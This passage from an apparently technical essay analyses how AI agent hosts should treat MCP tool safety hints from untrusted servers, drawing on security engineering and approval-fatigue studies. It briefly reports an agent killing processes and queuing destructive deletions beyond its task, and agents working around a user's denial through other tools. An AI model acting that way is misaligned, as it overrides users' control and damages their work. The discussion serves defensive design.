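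Afsar also found that, of the 194 servers that started and had any tools, 72 put hints on every tool and 122 on none. Partly labeled servers seem to be rare. The MCP project's own demonstration server was one until May 2026, and an earlier run of Afsar's study found four among 214, a discrepancy he reports but doesn't explain. A missing hint therefore usually reflects the server author's habits, and a client can't use it to tell a tool that deletes notes from one that searches them.

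## Fail-safe defaults and related rules in security engineering

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* for engineers who had to stop users of a shared computer from reading or changing one another's files. One of the paper's eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless a rule explicitly permits it, rather than allowing whatever no rule forbids.

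The argument for fail-safe defaults concerns what happens when somebody makes a mistake. Suppose the notebook host's developers want it to ask before running `delete_note` but not `search_notes`. They can list either the tools that may run without asking or the tools that require asking. If they forget to put `search_notes` on the first list, it triggers prompts, and an annoyed user reports the problem the same day. If they forget to put `delete_note` on the second, it runs without a prompt, and nobody notices until somebody needs the lease. Saltzer and Schroeder write that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse access, which people quickly detect, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They add that in any large system some objects will have been given too little thought, and an agent connected to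 a dozen servers is such a system.

The mislabeled read-only tools in GitHub's server were easy to notice because they caused needless approval requests. A deletion tool wrongly marked as read-only would not have drawn attention this way.

The argument is weaker for an agent host than for a shared computer, because the default is different. In 1975 the default was refusal, and a refused user had to find someone with the authority to grant access. A strict host only asks the user, who can say yes. A user who is tired of approving searches may switch to approving everything, and a mistake that would have been noticed then goes unnoticed. The same paper's principle of "psychological acceptability" addresses this problem by calling for an interface so easy that people routinely apply the protection correctly. The paper's glossary also defines a "prescript", which is much like the approval step,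 as a rule that someone must follow before getting access. A prescript is meant to create an opportunity for human judgment, but it doesn't ensure that anyone uses it.

### The half that the principle leaves out

Fail-safe defaults cover the case where a server sends no hint. In terms of the asymmetric rule, they are a reason to set the baseline high, but they don't settle who may move a decision away from it. A host can ask before running any unlabeled tool, as the principle recommends, and still run `delete_note` without asking once the server sends `readOnlyHint: true`. The host is still basing its decision on permission, but it gets that permission from the server it is guarding against.

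Saltzer and Schroeder treat this as a separate problem, which they call the dynamics of use. They ask whether a certain O'Hara could in any way get access to file X. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the record of who has access, whether O'Hara can change the record of who may change that record, and so on. The equivalent question for the notebook is whether the server could in any way get a deletion run unasked. Checking the host's current level for `delete_note` doesn't settle this, because the server may be able to lower that level with a hint or, if only trusted servers can do so, get itself counted as trusted.

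The asymmetric rule also needs a principle of authority, under which anybody may tighten a restriction but only particular parties may loosen it. It isn't among the eight principles of 1975, but several later systems are built around some version of it and show how it works in practice.

### Systems in which an addition can only tighten

In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, Myers and Liskov (1997) aimed to let people give private data to programs they distrust, such as an applet downloaded from the web, and still control where the program sends it. In their model, data carries a label made up of policies, each of which names an owner and the readers that owner allows. Someone may read the data only if every policy allows it.

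Suppose a tenant keeps notes about a flat under a policy that allows the tenant and a lawyer to read them. The landlord's inspection report has a policy that allows the landlord, the tenant, the lawyer and an insurer to read it. If a program summarizes both documents, the summary carries both policies, so only the tenant and the lawyer may read it. The program can remove readers from the summary or attach another policy, no matter who wrote the program. But letting the insurer read the summary requires a change to the tenant's policy, which only a program running with the tenant's authority can make. The landlord's consent doesn't help, because owners can loosen only their own policies.

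The web has a similar arrangement. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, defines a way for developers to control what a page can fetch or execute. The website sends a policy with the page, and the browser enforces it. If a page arrives with several policies, a request must satisfy all of them. The vendor CentralCSP gives the example of a page with one policy that forbids all connections and another that permits connections to one named site. The browser blocks the connection to that site, however the second policy is worded.

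According to Mozilla's *Policy Refinements with Multiple Headers*, Mozilla's developers considered several ways to resolve such conflicts and chose to enforce the intersection of the policies as the best balance between safety and flexibility. They also expected that a network's administrators and an application's programmers would often be different people. Under the intersection, the programmers can tighten the rules for their own page without violating the administrators' policy.

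This property also saves work. W3C's *Content Security Policy* text on embedded enforcement covers a page that will display another page in a frame only if the framed page accepts certain restrictions. If the framed page arrives with two policies, the browser needs to find only one that meets the requirement. It can ignore the other, because an additional policy can't undo the restrictions. Similarly, when a host applies the maximum, an administrator who has checked the baseline doesn't have to read every server's hints to know that none of them lowers it.

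Seccomp, a feature of the Linux operating system, comes closest to the rule of taking the maximum. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. With seccomp, a program can install a filter, a small piece of code that the kernel runs at each later system call. The filter returns a verdict. The strictest verdict ends the whole process and the most lenient allows the call. Between them are verdicts that return an error or refer the call to a supervising program for a decision. If there are several filters, the kernel acts on the strictest verdict, according to the kernel documentation that Debian distributes, so it takes a maximum over an ordered scale.

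The same documentation warns that adding restrictions can be harmful. An ordinary program may install a filter only after it has given up the ability to gain further privileges. This rule prevents it from imposing filters on a child process with greater privileges than its own. Although a filter can only restrict, a hostile one could interfere with a program that starts with an administrator's rights and makes a system call to give them up. The filter could skip that call and report success, and the program would continue with full rights as if it had dropped them.

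An untrusted party can therefore safely be allowed to tighten restrictions only if they affect its own actions. A warning hint should raise the level of caution only for tools from the server that sent it. If a host records warnings by tool name alone, any server can offer its own `delete_note`, mark it destructive, and trigger extra prompts for the notebook company's tool of the same name. If the host refuses destructive tools outright, the server could block the company's tool altogether.

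The table sets these systems beside the asymmetric rule and beside trust management, a family of systems that works the other way round.

| System | With no statement from anyone | Who may tighten | Who may loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized labels | anyone may read the data | any program, for its own output | each owner, for that owner's policy |
| Content Security Policy | the page may load what it likes | anyone who can add a policy | nobody, while the page is open |
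| Seccomp | the filter mechanism blocks nothing | the program, for itself and its children | nobody, while the program runs |
| Trust management | the system refuses | nobody, by adding a credential | those whom the local policy authorizes |
| Asymmetric rule | the host applies the baseline | any server, for its own tools | the user, an administrator or a trusted server |

None of the first three systems has a fail-safe default. They are permissive at first, and all their protections come from statements that someone added. Trust management has a fail-safe default, but its added statements loosen restrictions. The two principles are therefore independent, and a host needs to adopt each deliberately. Like the browser, a host that heeds every warning but has a baseline of 0 lacks a fail-safe default.

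### Statements that the holder can withhold

Trust management began with *Decentralized Trust Management* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy, 1996). The paper's program, PolicyMaker, decides whether to allow an action requested by a stranger. The stranger presents credentials, which are signed statements about what the holder of a cryptographic key may do. PolicyMaker approves the action only if it finds a chain of these statements leading from the local policy to the requester. Trust is "monotonic", meaning that each credential can only add to what somebody may do. In one of the paper's examples, a purchase order for up to $1,000,000 needs the signatures of at least three directors, so a fourth signature does no harm and a missing one can only lead to refusal.

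A later system, KeyNote, can return values from an ordered scale, such as "no access", "restricted access" and "full access". In *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999) state the property in reverse: removing a statement never raises the value. Losing a credential to a network failure can therefore never cause KeyNote to authorize something dangerous.

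A requester can also withhold a credential on purpose. Suppose a policy grants access to anyone who submits a set of credentials *C*, but refuses anyone who submits *C* plus a bad reference. A requester who has both will submit only *C*, so the policy keeps out only those who include the reference out of honesty or carelessness. To be safe against this, a policy must never grant less access when a requester submits more credentials, at least for credentials the requester can choose to withhold.

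This doesn't rule out negative information from other sources. Dung and Thang (2004), in *Trust Negotiation with Nonmonotonic Access Policies*, describe an auction site that admits clients who present a valid credit card and have no cheating on the site's own records. In their formal model, no negative condition may depend on an attribute that the client is expected to prove. They show that, under this rule, a client whose credentials suffice for access won't lose it by submitting more. They were concerned that a client might lose access to one service by showing credentials for another, but the rule also removes any advantage from hiding a credential. In their hospital example, a server for sensitive documents admits a doctor unless it knows of a conviction for carelessness, and it learns about convictions from recognized hospitals, not from the doctor.

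The condition is harder to meet when the negative records are scattered. *Nonmonotonic Trust Management for P2P Applications*, by Czenko, Tran and colleagues, considers an online community whose coordinators each keep a blacklist. A candidate can become a coordinator only if no existing coordinator objects. But failing to find an objection doesn't prove there is none if some coordinators were offline or their messages were lost. The paper suggests asking each coordinator in such cases to state explicitly that the candidate is not on the list. PolicyMaker's inventors handle canceled keys in much the same way. A revocation service frequently issues fresh certificates that only valid keys satisfy, and the policy requires a recent one. Both remedies require a positive statement instead of relying on the absence of a negative one, which might have been lost.

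A warning hint seems to be the kind of statement that these systems do not rely on, because the server controls whether it is sent and sending it can only make the host stricter. The asymmetric rule fails the *C* and *C*′ test because a server that sends a warning gets less freedom than one that omits it.

Whether a server can cause harm by withholding a warning depends on how the host's developers chose its baseline. If they chose one they would accept for a tool they know nothing about, withholding a warning exposes the host only to risks they had already accepted, and any warning adds protection. But if they chose a lax baseline because they expected dangerous tools to announce themselves, a dangerous tool can avoid scrutiny by omitting the warning. The code may be identical in both cases, including the comparison that treats an empty field as a waiver. So besides checking that the host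 takes the maximum correctly, a reviewer has to ask what the baseline would be if no server ever sent a warning.

The auction site's division of labor also suggests a partial remedy for withdrawn warnings. If the notebook company drops the destructive hint from `delete_note`, a host that recorded the earlier hint still has the warning, and the server can't withhold it. The host can keep the higher level of caution until the user agrees to the change. However, a company that corrects a mistaken warning then has to wait for each user's agreement. A dishonest company can also avoid the check by renaming the tool, so the remedy helps mostly against careless updates.

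*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), a joke published on April 1, is the best-known treatment of self-declared danger. It assigns a meaning to an unused bit in internet packets. Attack programs must set this "evil bit" to 1, and firewalls must drop incoming packets that have it set and must not drop any others. Dropping the marked packets would do little harm if the firewall still inspected the rest as before, which is what the asymmetric rule would recommend. The absurd part is the waiver, which tells systems to take no defensive measures against a packet whose bit is 0, even though a sender who has never heard of the scheme also sends 0. The comparison with tool hints is weaker in one respect, because nobody with good intentions has a reason to set the evil bit, whereas an honest notebook company does have a destructive tool and a reason to say so.

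### A filter binds its program, but a hint doesn't

Seccomp and the asymmetric rule combine statements in the same way, but the statements differ in kind. A seccomp filter takes effect whatever the program does afterwards. If the filter returns the strictest verdict, the process ends without executing the system call, according to Google's published copy of the kernel documentation. A browser similarly enforces a page's policy. In *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov enforce labels largely through analysis of the program's code before it runs. All of these statements are instructions to a mechanism that stands between a program and what it tries to reach, so they can be unwise but not false.

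A hint describes a tool and can be false. Once the host forwards a call, the tool's code runs as written, regardless of the hint's value.

As in seccomp, adding a statement never lowers the level the host decides on, the order in which statements arrive doesn't matter, and the host doesn't have to work out which of two conflicting statements is right. These properties follow from taking a maximum, so they hold whether or not the hints are true.

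Conclusions about the effects of a call don't carry over from seccomp filters to tool hints. Each added filter may reduce what a program can do, while a warning leaves the tool's abilities unchanged and only makes a call less likely to run without a person's approval. Filters are also more precise, because the kernel runs them at every system call and they can take the arguments into account, while a hint describes the whole tool in advance.

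Mistakes in hints are also harder to notice than mistakes in policies, and the argument for fail-safe defaults began with how mistakes are noticed. A web developer who writes too strict a policy sees the page break, usually during testing. A tool author who writes a wrong hint sees no effect, because the tool works the same with any combination of values. Users may eventually complain about a false warning, but a false waiver goes unnoticed until something goes missing. So even when everyone involved is honest, the hints that reach a host have had much less testing than the filters and policies that reach a kernel or a browser.

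Saltzer and Schroeder didn't count a feature as protection if it only prevents mistakes. They wrote that such features may be good enough that any remaining breach is probably deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim they provide security. A warning from an untrusted server is such a feature, since it helps against a confused model but not against a hostile author.

To make "read-only" binding, a host has to enforce the restriction at a point it controls. It can run a local server under a seccomp filter that blocks changes to files. If a server works on data the user keeps with another company, the user can give it an access token that permits only reading. As with a sandbox, the host may then lower the baseline for the kind of damage the restriction prevents. Neither method works for the notebook company's own server, because the company stores the notes and runs the code that deletes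 them.

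## The case for ignoring untrusted hints altogether

Untrusted hints were already in dispute when the original proposal was under review. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, who according to Dumbris wrote the proposal, went further. In a comment reproduced on the Model Context Protocol blog, he wrote that "Clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers". He applied this to every annotation, even a tool's display title, "but especially the ones that describe operational properties". The published compromise left the matter to each client.

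The blog now suggests asking whether any new annotation has to be trusted to be useful. A title doesn't, because the worst outcome is a bad display name, but `readOnlyHint` does, because a host can't sensibly skip a prompt based on an untrusted server's hint. The blog doesn't apply the test to `destructiveHint: true`. If a false warning wastes a click at worst, the warning is useful without trust, like a title, and Hosmer's rule throws away useful information. His rule is right if warnings can do more damage than that.

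### What the schema's sentence rules out

The schema still reflects Hosmer's position: "Clients should never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers." Model Context Protocol's *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a page for TypeScript developers, repeats this sentence word for word.

Read literally, the rule against basing tool decisions on untrusted hints covers warnings too. If a host would normally run `delete_note` at once but stops to ask the user because the server sent `destructiveHint: true`, it has based a decision on an untrusted hint. Holding the call back is a decision even if the user has the final say, because the call never runs if nobody answers.

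Two drafts in a documentation repository that MCP's maintainers archived in April 2025 have softer wording than the schema. *Add documentation for annotations in MCP* advises against decisions "based solely on" hints from untrusted servers. *Add documentation for tool annotations* restricts the advice to "security-critical decisions" and lists help with approval interfaces among the purposes of the hints. The drafts are weak evidence of what the protocol's designers meant, since a developer produced both with an AI coding tool and the schema has no "solely". Adding the word wouldn't settle the matter anyway. A ban on relying *solely* on hints would still cover a host with a baseline of 0 that stops to ask, because the warning is its only reason for stopping. The ban would also let a host count a false waiver as one reason among several, which is more dangerous than heeding a false warning.

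The schema's preceding sentence provides a better argument for a narrow reading. It gives the reason for the advice, which is that nobody guarantees that the hints describe the tool faithfully, so nobody's safety should depend on a hint being true. Safety does depend on that when a host skips a prompt because of a waiver, but not when it adds a prompt because of a warning, since a false warning leaves the tool no less guarded. The Model Context Protocol blog's advice to client developers fits this reading, because it tells them to treat untrusted hints as informational and keep their safety guarantees in deterministic controls.

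A host that follows the more cautious of its baseline and the hint still treats the hint as untrusted, which is all the Model Context Protocol page on tools requires. This goes against the schema's advice as written, but that advice isn't binding. Whether the advice is good depends on how warnings affect the people who receive them.

### How much attention a prompt gets

The most common complaint about prompts is that users stop reading them. A server that marks everything as destructive uses up attention that the user needs for other servers' prompts. Honest authors add to the problem when they write broad tools. For example, the `manage_files` tool in gyorgy's *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* has to carry the destructive warning even when it only reads.

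Research on browser warnings shows that people heed most warnings of some kinds, but the rate can differ greatly between browsers for the same kind of problem. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used data collected by Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million warnings shown to users. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, they clicked through a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

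The figures for agents are worse. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before many actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These users may not have been careless, because most of the commands were probably fine.

Measuring whether users pay attention to permission prompts requires planting a command they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

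Anthropic published the study while announcing a feature that replaces most prompts, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, and had less to lose than someone with a lease in the notebook. The decline over a session may also be partly due to differences between testers, if those who reached fifty prompts were the ones who clicked faster. Even so, it is hard to argue from these numbers that an extra prompt does no harm.

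They also give a rough idea of when the extra prompts are worth it. Suppose a host's present prompts cover *D* dangerous calls, and heeding warnings would add prompts for another *W*. Let *p* be the share of dangerous calls that the user catches now, and *q* the lower share after the extra prompts have worn the user down. The user catches *pD* calls now and would catch *q*(*D* + *W*) with the warnings, so the warnings help if

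*W* > *D*(*p* − *q*)/*q*.

If the extra prompts took a user all the way from 17% to 5%, *W* would have to be more than 2.4 times *D*. A large number of warnings about harmless tools would fall far short of that. But if the host otherwise shows no prompts, *D* is 0, and the warnings help if they cover even one dangerous call that the user catches. Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues traced show no prompts for MCP calls, while those that already ask at every call would show no additional ones. The fatigue objection is therefore strongest against hosts that ask about some calls and would ask about many more.

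One remedy is to cap the number of prompts that a server's warnings can cause, but the host then needs a way to handle calls past the cap. If it goes back to the baseline after ten prompts, and the baseline is 0, it runs the other thirty deletions without asking. If it refuses them, the user can't finish tidying the notebook. It is better to ask once about all the remaining calls and list the thirty titles.

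Some evidence suggests that people look more carefully when asked to approve more at once. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The comparison is imperfect, because someone may reject a plan just to get a different one. Asking users to approve a list of calls also works only if the host knows about the calls in advance. If the model requests deletions one at a time, the host has to hold them until it has a batch.

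A host can also respond to a warning with an automated check instead of a question. In the experiment with the paid testers, Claude Code's "auto mode", which uses a language model to review actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted; Anthropic reports that it missed 17% of them. On the caution scale, such a check would sit between running the call and asking about it, and it would not require the user's attention. But the user may not know why a call went through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and opaque automated review.

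Better labels would reduce unnecessary warnings at the source. An author can split `manage_files` into one tool per action, so that only the tool that deletes files carries a warning. gyorgy also describes a proposal to let the host send a call's arguments to the server beforehand and get back hints for that particular call. A host can accept such an answer from an untrusted server without accepting a waiver, provided the answer can cancel only that server's own general warning. The level of caution then falls no lower than the baseline, which would have applied anyway if the server had sent no hints.

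### Permissions that outlast the prompt

Many approval boxes have a button that stops the host from asking again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that Codex and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, distinguish a single approval from permission for a session or longer. It also cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

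The "always allow" button can cause a warning to reduce protection. Suppose the notebook's baseline is 1, so that without hints the host would ask about `delete_note` once per session. The server honestly marks the tool as destructive, and the host starts asking at every call. At the tenth prompt the user clicks "always allow", and the host stores the answer permanently, so the next day it runs deletions without asking. Without the hint, it would still have asked once. If the button covers all of the server's tools, a warning about one of them also removes protection from the rest.

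The guarantee of the maximum doesn't rule this out, because it covers what the host calculates, not how the user responds. That distinction doesn't help someone who has lost a note. A dishonest author could even send warnings hoping to tire users into granting a broad permission.

Many users do grant such permissions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 and had approved a prompt that didn't make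 the effect on the files clear in 31, with some reports in both groups. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, but they do show that some users who find prompts excessive turn them off or approve them without a clear idea of the effect.

The obvious remedy is to never let a prompt raised by a hint grant lasting permission. Applied strictly, this means a user deleting forty files must answer forty prompts, and can stop them only with the setting that turns off every check. A user who does that loses far more than the protection on one tool.

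A milder version avoids this. When the host asks only because of a warning, the box can have a button that permanently dismisses the warning and returns the level to *b*. In the example, the host would go back to asking once per session. No sequence of warnings and clicks in such boxes can then bring the level below the baseline. A user who wants `delete_note` to run without any questions can still choose that in the settings, where they aren't deciding in the middle of a task with thirty boxes left to answer.

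To do this, the host has to keep *b* and *s* separately until the user has answered. If it stores only the maximum, it can't distinguish a prompt that the baseline requires from one that a warning caused, so it can't determine which buttons to offer.

### Warnings that reach other tools and servers

Limiting a warning to the server that sent it works for `destructiveHint`, which concerns the effects of the server's own tool, but it works less well for warnings about a tool's output.

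Suppose an agent reads a web page with one server's tool and sends email with another's. If the page contains planted instructions, the harm comes from the email. The Model Context Protocol blog quotes a suggestion that once untrusted content has "tainted" a session, the host should either block any action that could send data out or require a person's approval for it. The host could use a hint to decide when to start treating the session as tainted. gyorgy describes a current proposal that would also let servers mark returned data as private or sensitive, so that a host could keep private data away from open-world tools.

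If untrusted servers can add caution, a weather server with a careless author could mark all its results as untrusted, and the user's email tool would stop working for the rest of the session. A company could also do this deliberately to disable a competitor's tool. Restricting the warning to the weather server's own tools would prevent this, but then it wouldn't guard the email tool, which is its purpose.

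The host can avoid the problem by ignoring the hint for this decision. It already has no reason to trust text from an untrusted server, so it can treat the session as tainted whenever such a server returns a result, whatever the server has declared. A server then can't influence the decision by adding or omitting a warning. This is Hosmer's rule, and it is the right one here. The drawback is that almost any session with an untrusted server becomes tainted, so the user has to approve every outgoing email.

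If that is too much, the host can let an explicit warning affect other servers' tools, as long as the host responds by asking the user and never by refusing the call. The confirmation box should name the server whose warning caused it and let the user clear the taint. A false warning then makes the email company's users click through some extra prompts, but they can still use the tool. Even this is too risky in an unattended session, where a question that nobody can answer amounts to a refusal.

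Warnings can also push a model toward tools that don't carry them. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another way after a user denies a request. If the user refuses a call to `delete_note`, the model may use `edit_note` to replace the text with a blank page, and an untrusted server may not have labeled that tool. According to Anthropic, a refusal in auto mode comes with an instruction not to work around it, but this depends on the model complying. The host could respond more firmly by asking the user about every further call to the same server until the user gives a new instruction. This adds a few prompts just after the user has shown that something is wrong.

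### When waiting does the harm

The caution scale ranks responses by how many calls they let through, which makes sense if the call itself is the danger. But some calls prevent harm, and delaying them is dangerous. Suppose an agent monitoring a company's systems overnight finds a thief using a stolen access token. The tool `revoke_token` would cancel it. Revocation is permanent and may cut off legitimate programs, so an honest author marks the tool as destructive. A host that heeds the warning asks for approval at three in the morning, and the thief can keep using the token until someone wakes up and responds. An emergency stop on a machine raises the same problem, with even less time to act.

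Exempting tools that stop or revoke things would be risky, because stopping things can also be destructive. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are units of running software on a cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An exemption based on the tool's name would also let the server's author lower the baseline.

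It is better for a person to authorize the tool in advance. An administrator who wants `revoke_token` to work at night can allow it by name for that server, and a warning doesn't override that permission. If the server later adds a new warning, the host should raise it when it receives the updated tool list rather than during an emergency. An administrator who relies on a server in an emergency has presumably looked into who runs it, so the server may no longer count as untrusted.

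The objection still holds for emergencies that nobody planned for. But it applies to any approval step, including one the baseline requires, so it is an odd reason to ignore warnings in particular. Most destructive calls aren't urgent. Deleting the lease, for example, can wait until tomorrow.

A host can avoid some of the delay by showing a warning without blocking the call. For example, it might run `archive_note` immediately and display a notice that the server marks the tool as destructive, with a button to restore the note. Some users already supervise agents this way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. This approach doesn't work for `delete_note`, because the notice would arrive after the note is gone.

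A notice also makes sense inside a box that the host would show anyway. It adds no prompt, and it fits even a literal reading of the schema because the hint doesn't change what the host does. But users may come to read the absence of a notice as a sign of safety, and a lying server could then get the benefit of a waiver by sending nothing. To prevent this, the host can write "the server has not said whether this tool deletes data" when a warning is missing or an untrusted server sends a waiver.

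### The rule with a ceiling

The asymmetric rule needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Let *c* be the strictest level at which the user can still let a call through, such as typing the note's title. For an untrusted server's own tools, the host applies

max(*b*, min(*s*, *c*)).

The result still never falls below the baseline, but a warning alone can no longer make a tool unusable while someone is there to answer. If an administrator has set the baseline to "refuse", that setting still applies, because the ceiling limits only the hint.

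In the notebook case with a baseline of 0, the warning makes the host stop at the request to delete the first of the forty notes. The host collects the other requests and shows one list of titles, including "Lease 2021". The user removes the lease from the list and approves the rest. A user who is tired of the question can press a button to dismiss the warning for `delete_note`, and the host then does what it would have done if the server had sent no hint. Dismissing the warning doesn't affect any other server's tools.

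Hosmer's rule is still the better choice for some hosts. If a host already asks the user before every call and has no stricter measure available, reading the hints adds code without any benefit. A host should also ignore warnings if it can't tell the prompts they cause from the prompts its baseline requires. Until its developers fix that, its "always allow" button can leave users with less protection than if the server had sent no warning.

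## When a host may accept a waiver

Suppose the notebook host keeps its baseline at 2 and accepts no waivers. To find notes to delete, the agent runs one search and opens sixty notes. The user has to approve sixty-one harmless calls before the first deletion, and will probably approve that too. If the user's attention declines over a session, as it did among Anthropic's paid testers, the prompts about reads make the prompts about deletions less useful.

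An accurate `readOnlyHint: true` on `search_notes` and `read_note` would remove all sixty-one prompts. The asymmetric rule lets the host act on that waiver if it has independent grounds to trust the server.

### Reasons to believe a server

A waiver is easiest to accept when one company runs both the host and the server. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, an enterprise can base policy on hints from its own internal servers, while hints from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". The company's developers gain nothing by lying to their colleagues, and anyone who finds a wrong hint knows whom to tell. In the blog's example, the servers are behind authentication, which keeps impostors out.

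A host may also accept a waiver if someone has checked the tool. A reviewer can read the code of `search_notes`, run it on a test notebook and see whether anything changes. The host then relies on the reviewer's judgment, and the server's hint only saves the reviewer from writing out the values by hand. But the check covers only the code that the reviewer saw. If the server runs on the user's machine, the host can insist on the same version of the package, but a remote server's owner can replace the code without any visible sign.

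The host may also be able to enforce the claim from outside the server, for example with a read-only access token. It then no longer matters whether the hint is true. A control justifies accepting only the claim it enforces, so a read-only token is no reason to accept `openWorldHint: false`.

Some restrictions that look like outside enforcement are applied by the server itself. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that offers only the tools marked read-only, and Dumbris reports that about 17% of users turn it on. The server filters tools using its own hints, so it would still offer a deletion tool wrongly marked read-only. Users may have good reason to trust GitHub, but a token without write permission would protect them even if GitHub made a mistake.

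In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog reported that most hosts used a much simpler test in practice. They trusted every installed server equally. Under that test, the protocol's requirement to distrust hints from untrusted servers never applies, because a host receives hints only from servers that someone has installed or connected.

The practice has some merit. An approval prompt does little against a malicious server that someone has installed on their own machine, because unless a sandbox confines it, its code could delete files without waiting for a tool call. A prompt also does little against the notebook company, which could delete the notes whenever it liked.

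But the prompt also guards against the model's mistakes, and a false waiver removes that protection whatever the author's motives. Before skipping the prompt for a call, the host needs to know that the hint is accurate. Installing the server shows only that the user wanted what it offers. A person can have good reasons for installing a notebook server without knowing whether its author labeled `delete_note` correctly.

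### Why honesty is not enough

The registry sample of Yao and colleagues includes destructive tools labeled safe, but their developers may have mislabeled them by mistake. Nobody seems to have measured how often developers get hints wrong by accident, but *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the prose descriptions that accompany hints with what the tools' code does. The study covered the 2,214 Python servers in an existing collection from the main MCP marketplaces. These servers had 19,200 tools, of which 17,030 had a description to compare.

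The DCIChecker program gathers the code behind each tool, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. It then gives a language model the code and the description and asks separately whether they are consistent and whether they are inconsistent. Models' answers tend to follow the framing of a question, so the two versions err in opposite directions. In a hand-labeled sample of real tools, the first question alone caught 47% of the inconsistent ones, while the second caught all of them but raised many more false alarms. When the two answers differ, the program asks the model to weigh the reasons given for each and decide.

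DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, which is 11.2% of those it compared and 9.9% of all the tools in the sample. It flagged at least one tool on 35% of the servers. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 unflagged ones by hand, and found 8 false alarms in the first group and 5 missed inconsistencies in the second. If those error rates hold for the whole collection, the true share of inconsistent tools is nearer 13% of those compared, because the unflagged group is much larger and would contain more missed inconsistencies than there are false alarms.

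Most of these inconsistencies have little to do with hints. In the most common kind, at 35.4% of cases, the description covers more than the code does. For example, a tool may be described as searching local and cloud files but search only the local ones. Its read-only hint could still be true. Undeclared side effects are more relevant, and they were the main problem in 24.8% of cases, or about 2.8% of the tools compared. Shi and colleagues give the examples of a file search that changes the permissions of the folder it searches and another that uploads the user's query. But this group also includes tools whose descriptions omit their heavy use of computing power, which no hint covers.

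The 2.8% comes from comparing the code with each tool's name, argument schema and prose description. The researchers didn't examine the hints, so the figure doesn't estimate how many waivers are false. A tool whose description omits a side effect may still carry a correct `readOnlyHint: false`, and one with an accurate description may carry a wrong hint copied from another tool. But Shi and colleagues point to causes that can also make a hint false, including imprecise specifications, outdated documentation, features that gradually changed and deliberate deception. One tool in their sample is described as a weather forecast but looks up exchange rates. That seems more like a mistake than deception, but confusing `read_note` with `delete_note` in the same way would be serious.

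Their opening example is harder to classify. A weather tool returns the forecast, but also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Its author may consider this ordinary bookkeeping and mark the tool read-only in good faith, while a user who cares about the profile would disagree. So even when the author is honest, the host needs the author's definition of "read-only" before it relies on the label.

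The errors also cluster within servers. Servers with three or more inconsistent tools made up 8.3% of the sample but 60.3% of the cases. Shi and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of error recur within a server partly because of shared templates and habits. A reviewer who finds one wrong hint therefore has reason to check the server's other tools before accepting any of its waivers.

An ordinary security scan is a poor substitute for such a check because it looks for different problems. Of 197 tools that the researchers had confirmed as inconsistent, Agent Scan flagged 50 and MCP-Shield flagged 21. DCIChecker flagged 192, though the comparison favors it because the sample came from its own results. A clean report from one of the other scanners is therefore weak evidence that a tool does what it claims.

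### Weighing a false waiver against a prompt

If a server's author is honest but fallible, a host can treat a false waiver as an accident with a certain probability. Let *f* be the chance that the waiver is false, *L* the loss from a call that runs unasked because of it, and *k* the cost of the prompt that the waiver saves. The host should accept the waiver if

*f* × *L* < *k*.

As a made-up example, suppose answering a prompt takes five seconds of the user's time, worth 5 cents, and losing a note such as the lease costs the user $200. The host should then accept the waiver only if the chance that it is false is below 1 in 4,000. If the notebook keeps deleted notes for a month, and restoring one takes $5 worth of time, the chance only has to be below 1 in 100. The host could therefore accept a hint in this notebook that would be too risky in the first, even from the same author.

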